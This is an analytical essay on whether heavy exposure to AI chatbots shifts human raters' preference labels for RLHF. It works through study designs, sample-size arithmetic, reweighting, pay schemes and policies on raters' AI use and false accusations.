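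log-odds of choosing A = (r_A − r_B) + γ·E·(x_A − x_B)

E is the rater's exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for heavy use. The feature x could be length, or a classifier's estimate of how much a response resembles one model's style. γ (gamma) measures how much exposure changes the value raters place on x. The scores r_A and r_B already reflect whatever an unexposed rater likes about each response, including its style.

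Suppose A scores 0.2 higher than B in quality and has one unit more of the chatbot style. If γ is 0.3, an unexposed rater has log-odds of 0.2 of choosing A and does so 55% of the time. A heavily exposed rater has log-odds of 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 and chooses A 62% of the time. If the two responses had the same amount of the style, the extra term would be zero and both raters would choose A 55% of the time. A study with few response pairs that differ strongly in style could therefore miss a real shift in taste.

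Because both groups judge the same pairs, an analyst can estimate each pair's quality gap from everyone's choices, and γ from how the groups' choices differ. The analyst should name the main feature before seeing the data, because testing many features will probably produce some differences by chance.

A γ of 0.3 would be a large effect, raising the odds of choosing A by 35%. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, and one standard deviation more vocabulary variety raised them by 16.8%. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses a similar formula and reports larger coefficients for length, 0.169 and 0.394 in two sets of votes. It also cites 0.249 from Arena.ai, a voting site whose method it follows. These studies scale length differently, so the comparison is rough. All of these figures also measure people's total preference for a feature, whereas γ measures only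 how much exposure changes that preference. If length normally has a coefficient of 0.25 and heavy use raises it by a third, γ is about 0.08. In the example above, the exposed rater would then choose A 57% of the time instead of 62%.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose light users choose the chatbot style in 50% of evenly matched pairs and heavy users choose it in 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments per group is:

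n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.05)² ≈ 1,560

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The formula assumes that each judgment comes from a different person. Fifty judgments from one person partly repeat the same information, because someone who likes bullet points will like them in many pairs.

A within-person correlation of 0.05 would mean that raters' averages vary with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The company then has to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45, which brings it to about 5,400 judgments, or 108 people, per group.

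| Judgments per person | People per group | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 20 | 153 | 3,060 |
| 50 | 108 | 5,400 |
| 200 | 86 | 17,200 |

Extra judgments from the same people soon add little. Going from 50 to 200 judgments per person reduces the number of people needed by only 22 per group, while more than tripling the total number of labels. The study would need at least 78 people per group however many judgments each person made. These figures assume a value for the correlation between judgments by the same person, which a company should estimate in a pilot. If it were 0.10, the study would need about 185 people per group instead of 108 at 50 judgments each.

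Analyses that ignore the correlation between votes from the same person can make results look more certain than they are. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals treat every vote as independent and can't account for people who voted repeatedly.

The size of the expected effect matters even more. Detecting a difference between 55% and 62% would take only about 50 people per group, with 50 judgments each. Detecting the difference between 55% and 57% that follows from a γ of 0.08 would take almost 700 people per group. The company could reduce that number to about 170 by choosing pairs in which A has two units more of the style instead of one. For a study of taste, finding or editing such pairs may be cheaper than recruiting hundreds more raters.

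### What happens when people are in the wrong group

Errors in measuring exposure make a real difference look smaller. Suppose heavy users choose the chatbot style 58% of the time and light users 50%, a gap of 8 percentage points. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, the averages become:

group labeled heavy: 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 50% = 56.4%

group labeled light: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 58% = 51.6%

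The gap is now 4.8 points, or 60% of the true gap. The company would need almost three times as many people to detect it with the same reliability.

If the company knows the error rate, for instance from volunteers' chat histories, it can divide the observed gap by 0.6 to recover the true one, though the uncertainty grows by the same factor. It can also leave out people who report hours near the cutoff. With a cutoff of five hours a week, someone who reports four could easily belong on either side, but someone who reports 20 is unlikely to be a light user.

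This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to taste. If people who like chatbots exaggerate how much they use them, the group labeled heavy users will contain too many people who like the chatbot style. The errors could then create a difference between the groups that exposure didn't cause.

### How often people repeat their own choices

People often change their minds within days about which of two responses is better, whatever their AI use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

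A rater who had a favorite in every pair but picked it only 80% of the time would agree with herself 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only 75 pairs, the observed 68% is compatible with true rates from about 57% to 79%, and probably with a wider range because the pairs came from so few people. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, though some would probably have picked the same side again if forced to choose.

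Consistency can be much higher on other material. For *WorldJen* (2026), one annotator compared 750 pairs of AI-generated videos twice and made the same choice for 89.7% of them, while different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time. The annotator who repeated the comparisons called one video much better in more than half of them, so many of the choices may have been easy. A company should measure consistency on its own pairs rather than borrow a published figure.

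Repeated pairs help to distinguish a difference in taste from a difference in effort. Liu and colleagues, whose model of annotation allows for tired or lazy annotators, give a formula for how often a person's two labels on one pair should match:

repeat agreement = 1/2 + c × (1 − d) / 2

Here c is the share of pairs that she judges carefully, and d is the chance that she is undecided and guesses when she is careful. An agreement rate of 68% makes c × (1 − d) equal to 0.36, but it isn't enough to determine c and d separately. She might have been careful with only 36% of the pairs and perfectly consistent on those, or careful with all of them but undecided on 64%.

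Comparing heavy and light AI users on consistency and accuracy helps show whether carelessness explains a difference in their style preferences. Suppose raters in both groups choose the chatbot style 60% of the time when they are paying attention, but heavy users click at random on a quarter of the pairs. Heavy users would then choose the style 57.5% of the time, which looks like a slightly weaker preference for it. They would also repeat their own choices less often when shown the same pair again, and score lower on pairs where one response contains an error. If heavy users differ from light users on style but are equally consistent and accurate, carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference.

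With ten repeats from each of 108 people, the company could detect a difference between the groups of roughly six percentage points in consistency. But ten repeats are far too few to judge one person. Liu and colleagues calculate that in three of the datasets they examined, even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, because so many pairs were close calls.

Repeated items should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. They also rated pairs of identical responses, and correctly gave them the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Identical responses have no right answer in a preference test, but if a group chose the left one much more than half the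 time, its members were probably not reading.

### From matched groups to random assignment

The same 70 pairs can be used in four kinds of study, which differ in how well they show that AI use caused a difference. The weakest compares people who already differ in their AI use. The company would match each heavy user with a light user of similar age, gender, education, occupation and country, so that a surplus of programmers among the heavy users, for example, wouldn't distort the result. Matching can't show whether people's tastes came from using AI or led them to use it. But this study takes only a week or two, so it's a sensible way to start. If it finds no difference, a longer and more expensive study may not be worthwhile.

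Following the same people over time is better because their upbringing, education and earlier tastes stay the same. The company would give them the same pairs again after six months or a year, then compare people whose AI use had risen with people whose use hadn't. The comparison is needed because everyone's taste may change for other reasons, and responses from an old model may come to look dated even to people who rarely use AI. The questions also have to stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about "an AI chatbot" at the start of their trial but later asked about the particular chatbot each person had used, so they couldn't use the first answer as a baseline for the later ones.

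Ordinary inconsistency is less of a problem in such a study than the 68% figure suggests, because it should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. Suppose people whose AI use has risen judge 1,000 pairs a second time and change their choice on 320. If their taste is stable, about 160 changes should be toward the chatbot style and 160 away from it. If 190 are toward it and 130 away, these people now choose the style 6 percentage points more often, a larger imbalance than inconsistency alone would usually produce. Their taste could still have changed because of a new job that also made them use AI more.

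New annotators offer a clearer starting point because a labeling company could test them before their first shift, then again after 50, 200 and 500 hours of reading AI responses. The company knows their hours and which models wrote the text, so it doesn't have to rely on their memory for this part of their exposure. It can also compare them with people who have been hired but haven't started. If the two groups chose alike when they were hired, but in June those who started in March choose differently from those about to start, the work probably changed the March group.

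However, besides reading AI text, new annotators also learn the company's guidelines and get corrections from reviewers. An annotator who has spent 200 hours under a rule that favors shorter responses may prefer them because of the rule. People who dislike AI prose may also quit sooner, which would make the remaining annotators look fonder of it. The company should therefore compare each annotator's later choices with those on her first test, and try to retest those who leave.

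Of these designs, only random assignment can remove other explanations without adjustment, because chance decides who is exposed. Researchers can control chatbot use for weeks, as Shi and colleagues did in their trial with OpenAI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks or to do an activity without AI.

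Dropout can undo the benefit of randomization. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only 981, or 39%, after excluding those who missed too many daily tasks or surveys. At that rate, a company would have to enroll about 280 people per group to finish with 108. If people who dislike chatbots drop out of the heavy-use group, heavy use will appear to make people like chatbot prose more, even if it doesn't. The company should ask everyone to take the final test, including people who ignored their instructions, and analyze them in their original groups. Paying people to finish can also help. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a $10 bonus, spread over three weeks, to people who completed all 12 sessions.

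Assigning participants a chatbot style may be more useful than assigning them an amount of use. Everyone would use an assistant for the same time each day, so no one would have to give up AI. Half would get an assistant that praises their questions and uses many headings, and the other half would get a plain one with the same underlying model. After a month, both groups would judge the same pairs of responses. If each group favored the style it had been using, that would be direct evidence that exposure changes taste.

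Even this experiment would cover only a month of use. Another four weeks may barely affect someone who has talked to ChatGPT every day for three years, so finding no change wouldn't show that the earlier years had no effect.

### Too few non-users, and unusual ones

Crowdworkers who use AI are hard to compare with those who have never used it, because the second group is so small. Among the participants who returned for PRISM-X in September 2025, only 2.1%, or about 11 people, had never used a language model. At that rate, a company would have to screen more than 5,000 workers to find 108 who had never used one.

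Non-users are common in the general population but differ from users in other ways, such as age. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said they never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). The share was 34% among people under 30 and 77% among those 65 and older. A company that compared typical non-users with typical daily users would partly be comparing older people with younger ones.

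Matching by age wouldn't make the groups equivalent, because many people avoid chatbots for reasons that could affect their ratings. Of the non-users in this survey, 83% cited a lack of interest, 79% concern about their personal information, and 76% distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Someone who distrusts chatbots might prefer a cautious response with sources, and would still prefer it if she started using one. Retesting non-users after they start using chatbots would take a long time, since only 5% said they were extremely or very likely to use one in the next 12 months.

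Rating soon exposes non-users to AI prose. A person who rates 70 pairs reads up to 140 AI responses, so her first few choices may be the only ones she makes as someone new to it.

Comparing degrees of exposure is more practical. A company could recruit people who use chatbots for less than an hour a week and people who use them for more than ten. Both groups have chosen to use AI, so they probably differ less in their basic attitude to it, but they also differ less in exposure. If light users have an exposure of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, they choose A 56% of the time in the earlier example, and the gap to heavy users shrinks from about 7 points to 6. This small reduction assumes that taste changes steadily with use. If most of the change happens in the first few hours, both groups will already have changed, and the study will find almost no difference between them.

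Comparing users of different assistants avoids part of this problem. Suppose one group mainly uses ChatGPT and another mainly uses Claude, both groups use their assistant equally often, and both judge pairs with one response in each assistant's style. If the ChatGPT users choose the ChatGPT style 56% of the time and the Claude users choose it 48% of the time, a general liking for AI prose can't explain the 8-point gap, because both responses are AI prose, and neither can total use, because it is the same in both groups.

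People may have chosen their assistant because they already liked how it writes. A company can reduce this problem by recruiting people whose employer chose the assistant, as long as their jobs are similar. Better still, it could randomly assign volunteers a free subscription to one of the two assistants. It would also have to check that they used it, since many people have accounts with several.

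### What the results would mean

The meaning of a difference depends on which pairs it appears in and on how people came to be in their groups.

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| After random assignment, the group with more exposure to a style chooses it more often | Exposure made people like the style |
| After random assignment, that group chooses it less often | People grew tired of the style |
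| Matched heavy and light users choose differently | Their tastes differ, but the cause is unknown |
| Users of two assistants each favor their own assistant's style | Familiarity, or an earlier taste that guided their choice of assistant |
| Heavy users find more errors, whichever response has the chatbot style | Greater skill or knowledge |
| Heavy users are closer to 50% on every kind of pair and less consistent on repeats | Less care |
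| The averages match, but heavy users vary more from person to person | Some came to like the style and others tired of it |
| A difference appears in ordinary work but not under supervision | Copying from a chatbot |

Several of these could occur together. Heavy users might be better at finding errors and also fonder of headings. A reward model trained on their labels would then be more accurate but would also reward headings more. A company that measured only how often the two groups agreed would miss both changes.

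Finding no significant difference is informative only if the study was large enough. With 108 people per group and 50 judgments each, the margin of error for the gap is about 3.5 percentage points. Even if both groups in the study chose the chatbot style half the time, the true rate among heavy users could still be 3 points higher or lower than in the other group. Before collecting data, the company should decide how large a gap would matter for the assistant it is training. If 2 points would matter, the study needs either several times as many people or a stronger contrast in style within each pair.

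## What should labs and labeling companies do about AI-exposed raters?

For now, labs and labeling companies should probably keep both heavy and light AI users, record how much AI each person uses, and find out whether the two groups' labels differ before excluding anyone. Nobody has shown which way exposure moves ratings, so a company that screens people by it could be turning away its best judges. Labels copied from an AI are easier to decide about because they don't record the rater's judgment, but most ways of punishing copying also hurt some honest workers.

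### What researchers do now

AI companies publish little about how they handle raters' AI use, so the most complete information on current practice comes from academics. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language-model use in their data. The problem is probably more common than that, since 60% of researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

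Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected some AI use and 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one warned workers about AI, 19 added attention checks, 10 disabled copying and pasting, and six used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. Attention checks offer little protection, since Westwood's AI agent passed nearly all of those it was given. Ten researchers had expected AI use but done nothing about it, and half of them hadn't known what to do.

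Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect answers they found, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without special treatment. Thirteen took no action against the workers. Only five had used a detection tool, so most of the 17 who rejected submissions must have relied on signs such as style and speed, or on the workers' own admissions.

Of the 120 people who answered a question about when AI use is acceptable, 61 accepted it for limited purposes, most often polishing language, and 40 accepted it in studies of AI use itself. Fourteen said it was never acceptable, often arguing that anyone content with AI-written answers has no reason to pay people for them.

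These answers concern AI use during a writing task, and leave open what to do about raters who follow the rules at work but spend their evenings talking to chatbots.

### Avoid exposed raters, prefer them, or keep both

A company could treat exposure as contamination and recruit people who have had little of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why a shift that raters share is hard to remove. The paper is about stress, but its reasoning also fits AI exposure. If most raters have shifted the same way, collecting more labels doesn't correct the average, just as it doesn't correct for copying, and only makes the company more confident in the wrong number. There is reason to recruit lightly exposed raters soon, because they are already scarce and their labels today may become the only record of what people liked before they got used to chatbots.

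The opposite view is that regular users are better judges, and that the inexperienced rater's label is the one that needs correcting. Regular users know what mistakes chatbots make and what happens when someone acts on an answer, and they will use the assistant most. A newcomer may enjoy a reply that opens by praising her question, but someone who reads 20 such openings a day may not. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of warm chatbots faded over a month, so a newcomer's rating could be a poor guide to what she will want later.

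If a company keeps both groups and reports their results separately, it doesn't have to assume that either view is right. It also avoids the unknown effects of excluding raters, which can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That filter had nothing to do with AI use, and one based on exposure might change much less, but a company that never hired the excluded group couldn't find out. The weakness of keeping both groups is that the company still has to decide which results to follow when it trains an assistant.

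### Whose taste should count?

Part of the disagreement is about whether AI use makes raters' preferences better informed, and a company can partly test this. Suppose heavy AI users prefer bold headings in instructions for canceling a gym membership. The company could time people as they follow the instructions with and without headings. If the headings also help people new to AI, heavy users have learned something true about them. If ChatGPT users like the headings but equally heavy users of a plainer assistant don't, familiarity is the more likely explanation, and neither group's preference deserves extra weight.

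No experiment can settle whom the assistant should please. Its users are the obvious answer, but other people also read what it writes, such as the recipient of an AI-drafted condolence letter. A company that wants new customers also has reason to please people who find today's assistants irritating.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a company's choice of annotators depends on why it wants their judgments. Annotators may be extending the designers' own preferences to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercising some authority as representatives of the public. The last column of the table below applies his argument to AI exposure.

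| Purpose of the label | Whom to recruit | When exposure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the company's rules | People who judge as the designers would | When it leads them away from the rules |
| Establish a fact | People with relevant knowledge | When it makes them more or less accurate |
| Learn what users like | A sample resembling the users | When the pool's exposure differs from the users' |
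| Give the public a say | A random, representative sample | When people who avoid AI are missing |

Companies have collected preference labels for different purposes. Coyne points out that OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and that they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. If exposure to AI changed raters' taste, that would be an error to correct in OpenAI's project, but it could be part of what Anthropic wanted to measure.

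Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators to suit each one. A company could ask experts about accuracy, a sample of users about tone, and trained contractors about its rule against flattery. This costs more than asking one person for an overall verdict, but the company could choose who checks facts such as tax deadlines without first deciding whose taste in formatting, such as headings, should count.

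### What the practical measures cost

| Measure | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI during rating | Enforcement | Raters hide their use |
| Permitted and logged use | Logging and review | Labels move toward the model's |
| Pay for careful judgment | Extra labels for checking | Some schemes reward copying |
| Quotas by exposure | Finding rare raters | People misreport their AI use to qualify |
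| Reweighting by exposure | Exposure data on raters and users | Less precise results |
| Separate reward models | Less training data for each | The company must choose between them |
| Published exposure statistics | A questionnaire | Raters in small pools may be recognizable |

Finding the few heaviest AI users would help more than banning AI use. Asking crowdworkers not to use AI has had more effect on how much use they admit to than on how much they actually use it. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, leaving out 21 of the 408 workers would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. They recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, which should be easier for a labeling company that employs the same people for months.

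Permitting some AI use works only if raters understand the rule. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed and surveyed freelancers and clients, and found that the two groups often disagreed about which tasks were minor enough for AI. Some clients with a "no AI" policy still allowed it for drafting. A clearer rule would let raters ask a chatbot to check a date or run code, but not to judge which response is better. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which tool a worker used, what they used it for, and how much they relied on it.

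### Paying for careful judgment

Paying raters more isn't enough to prevent AI use, because AI assistance on Prolific was more common in studies that paid better. Rushed deadlines also undermine a company's ban on AI. Freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that they took large, rushed, badly paid jobs as permission to use AI, and one called a request for 500 Excel tasks by the next Wednesday "a clear green light".

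Companies can also tie pay to quality. Liu and colleagues compare a single bonus for passing a quality check with pay that rises steadily with the number of items passed. They measure how much worse off the company is than if it could directly see how careful each annotator was. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, where n is the number of items checked, and in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the loss by about 75% with steadily rising pay, but only by about 56% with the bonus. One reason is that a careful annotator can lose the whole bonus through bad luck and will want higher pay to accept that risk.

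The checks could be repeated pairs, which cost less than hiring experts to review labels. But Liu and colleagues assume that careless annotators click at random rather than ask a chatbot. Suppose a company repeats 20 pairs and pays a rater $1 for each one she answers the same way both times. An honest rater who repeats her choice 68% of the time earns $13.60, while a rater who copies a chatbot that gives the same answer 95% of the time earns $19.

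Paying for agreement with other raters has a similar flaw. Zhang and colleagues simulated pools of raters in which some copied GPT-4. In at least a tenth of the pools, scoring by plain agreement ranked a real annotator above a cheat no more than 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their own score, which credits only what a rater's choices add to the chatbot's, was far more reliable.

Even so, some real annotators scored below the average cheater. A heavy chatbot user whose own preferences resemble the chatbot's would probably also score lower than an equally careful light user. It is therefore safer to use the score to award a small bonus on top of decent pay than to withhold wages.

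### How reweighting changes a result

If a rater pool has too many heavy AI users, a company can give their labels less weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow a standard formula from survey research:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

Suppose a pool has 80 heavy users, of whom 60% choose response A, and 20 light users, of whom 40% do. A wins 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 votes. If the company wants the two groups to count equally, a heavy user's vote gets a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and a light user's gets 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The result is a tie:

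48 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5 = 30 + 20 = 50

| Target population | Heavy user's weight | Light user's weight | A's win rate | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% heavy users, like the pool | 1 | 1 | 56% | 100 |
| 50% heavy users | 0.625 | 2.5 | 50% | 64 |
| 30% heavy users | 0.375 | 3.5 | 46% | 39 |

The votes are the same in every row, so the winner depends on whom the company wants to please. The last column shows how many equally weighted votes would give the same precision. That number falls because the result comes to depend heavily on 20 people's votes.

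Eckman and colleagues tested the method on simulated judgments of offensive tweets. Half of the simulated population was quick to take offense, but that half supplied only a third of the labels. Duplicating its labels made a model's predicted probabilities about as accurate as those of a model trained on a balanced pool, but hardly changed the model's yes-or-no classifications. The improvement could still matter for reward models, which learn from probabilities. For hate speech, which was rarer, the method helped only on the most ambiguous tweets.

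Reweighting works only if the company knows what share of its raters and what share of its users are exposed to AI, and if exposure affects the labels. An AI company could estimate its users' exposure from its own logs, but these omit their use of other companies' assistants.

Weighting can't recover the views of people who aren't in the pool. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025) gives the example of a technology survey with no elderly rural respondents. If the pool above had no light users, the formula would divide by zero. If the two groups should count equally and 60% of heavy users choose A, A's true win rate could be anything from 30%, if no light users would choose it, to 80%, if all of them would. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a tool for checking estimates of this kind, recommends collecting labels from the missing group, narrowing the claim to people the sample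 covers, or reporting such a range.

Full-time raters will almost always have more exposure to AI text than ordinary users, because they read it at work. To include people with an ordinary user's exposure, a company has to hire some raters for only a few hours.

Quotas can fill the gap with real labels, but they also give people a reason to lie about their AI use. Suppose 100 of 5,000 crowdworkers have never used a chatbot, and 5% of the other 4,900 falsely say they haven't in order to qualify. The company would admit those 245 people along with the 100 real non-users, so 71% of its "unexposed" group would have used a chatbot. A quota for light users is safer because many more people qualify.

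### Separate reward models and shared ones

A company could train one reward model on heavy users' labels and another on light users' labels to see which responses the groups score differently. But if light users supply 20% of the labels, their model has only a quarter as much training data, and that alone could make the models differ. The company should also train a model on an equally small random sample of heavy users' labels. If this model differs from the full heavy-user model as much as the light-user model does, there is little evidence that the groups' tastes differ.

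Using both models in a product is harder to justify. A company could train one assistant for experienced users and another for newcomers, but each group might then get more and more of what it already likes.

A shared model makes better use of the data. *BA-DPO* (2026) adjusts for annotators' bias toward features such as length, and one version estimates an average bias plus a deviation for each annotator. Coyne also describes jury learning, a 2022 method that models every annotator in a dataset and lets developers choose which groups decide and in what proportions. If the groups were heavy and light AI users, a company could change their proportions later without collecting new labels. Both approaches require the company to record who gave each label.

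### What to publish with a dataset

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the data available for analysis usually lack raters' exposure history, such as the content they saw earlier and the time they spent on the task. A company that already gives its raters a questionnaire could add AI use to that history with little extra work.

A useful entry might report that 30% of raters used chatbots for less than an hour a week, 45% for one to ten hours, and 25% for more. It should also state the rule on AI use during the task, since "human annotation" can include help from a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to report how they filtered their data and to compare results before and after filtering. For preference labels, the company could report how often raters in each exposure group chose the longer response, with and without the labels it removed.

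### False accusations and honest answers

A false accusation can cost a rater her income, and repeated checks make a false accusation likely. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest work and its errors are independent, an honest rater who submits 20 justifications has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the detector would probably keep wrongly flagging the same people, such as those who write formally.

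People may also suspect some social groups of using AI more than others. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) found some evidence of this in experiments set in online freelance marketplaces. Participants also associated AI writing with lower quality, which reduced a worker's chances of getting further jobs, so a rater could lose work over an untested suspicion.

A company should tell a rater which of her labels it doubts and let her respond before it decides anything. It could also pay her to rate similar pairs under supervision. If she chooses and writes much as she did before, the accusation looks weak. A supervised session also doesn't require reviewers to reveal the signs they look for.

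Harsh penalties also make it harder to learn how common AI use is. When Hwang and colleagues showed 100 freelancers real clients' policies, many saw a ban as a reason to keep quiet about using AI, since admitting it would only confirm that they had broken the rule. They were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that allowed it. The study recorded their reactions to the policies and did not observe their behavior, but those reactions are consistent with the silence of the Prolific workers whom Xu and Malkin flagged.

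Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder", on which minor uses need no report, larger contributions need an explanation, and full automation may need approval in advance. For raters, using AI to look up a word might need no report, using it to check a fact might need a note, and asking it which response is better might disqualify the label. Some penalty has to remain even for reported use, or a rater could copy every label from an AI, report it and collect full pay. The company could pay for copied labels the first time a rater reports them, and dismiss only raters who keep copying or hide it.
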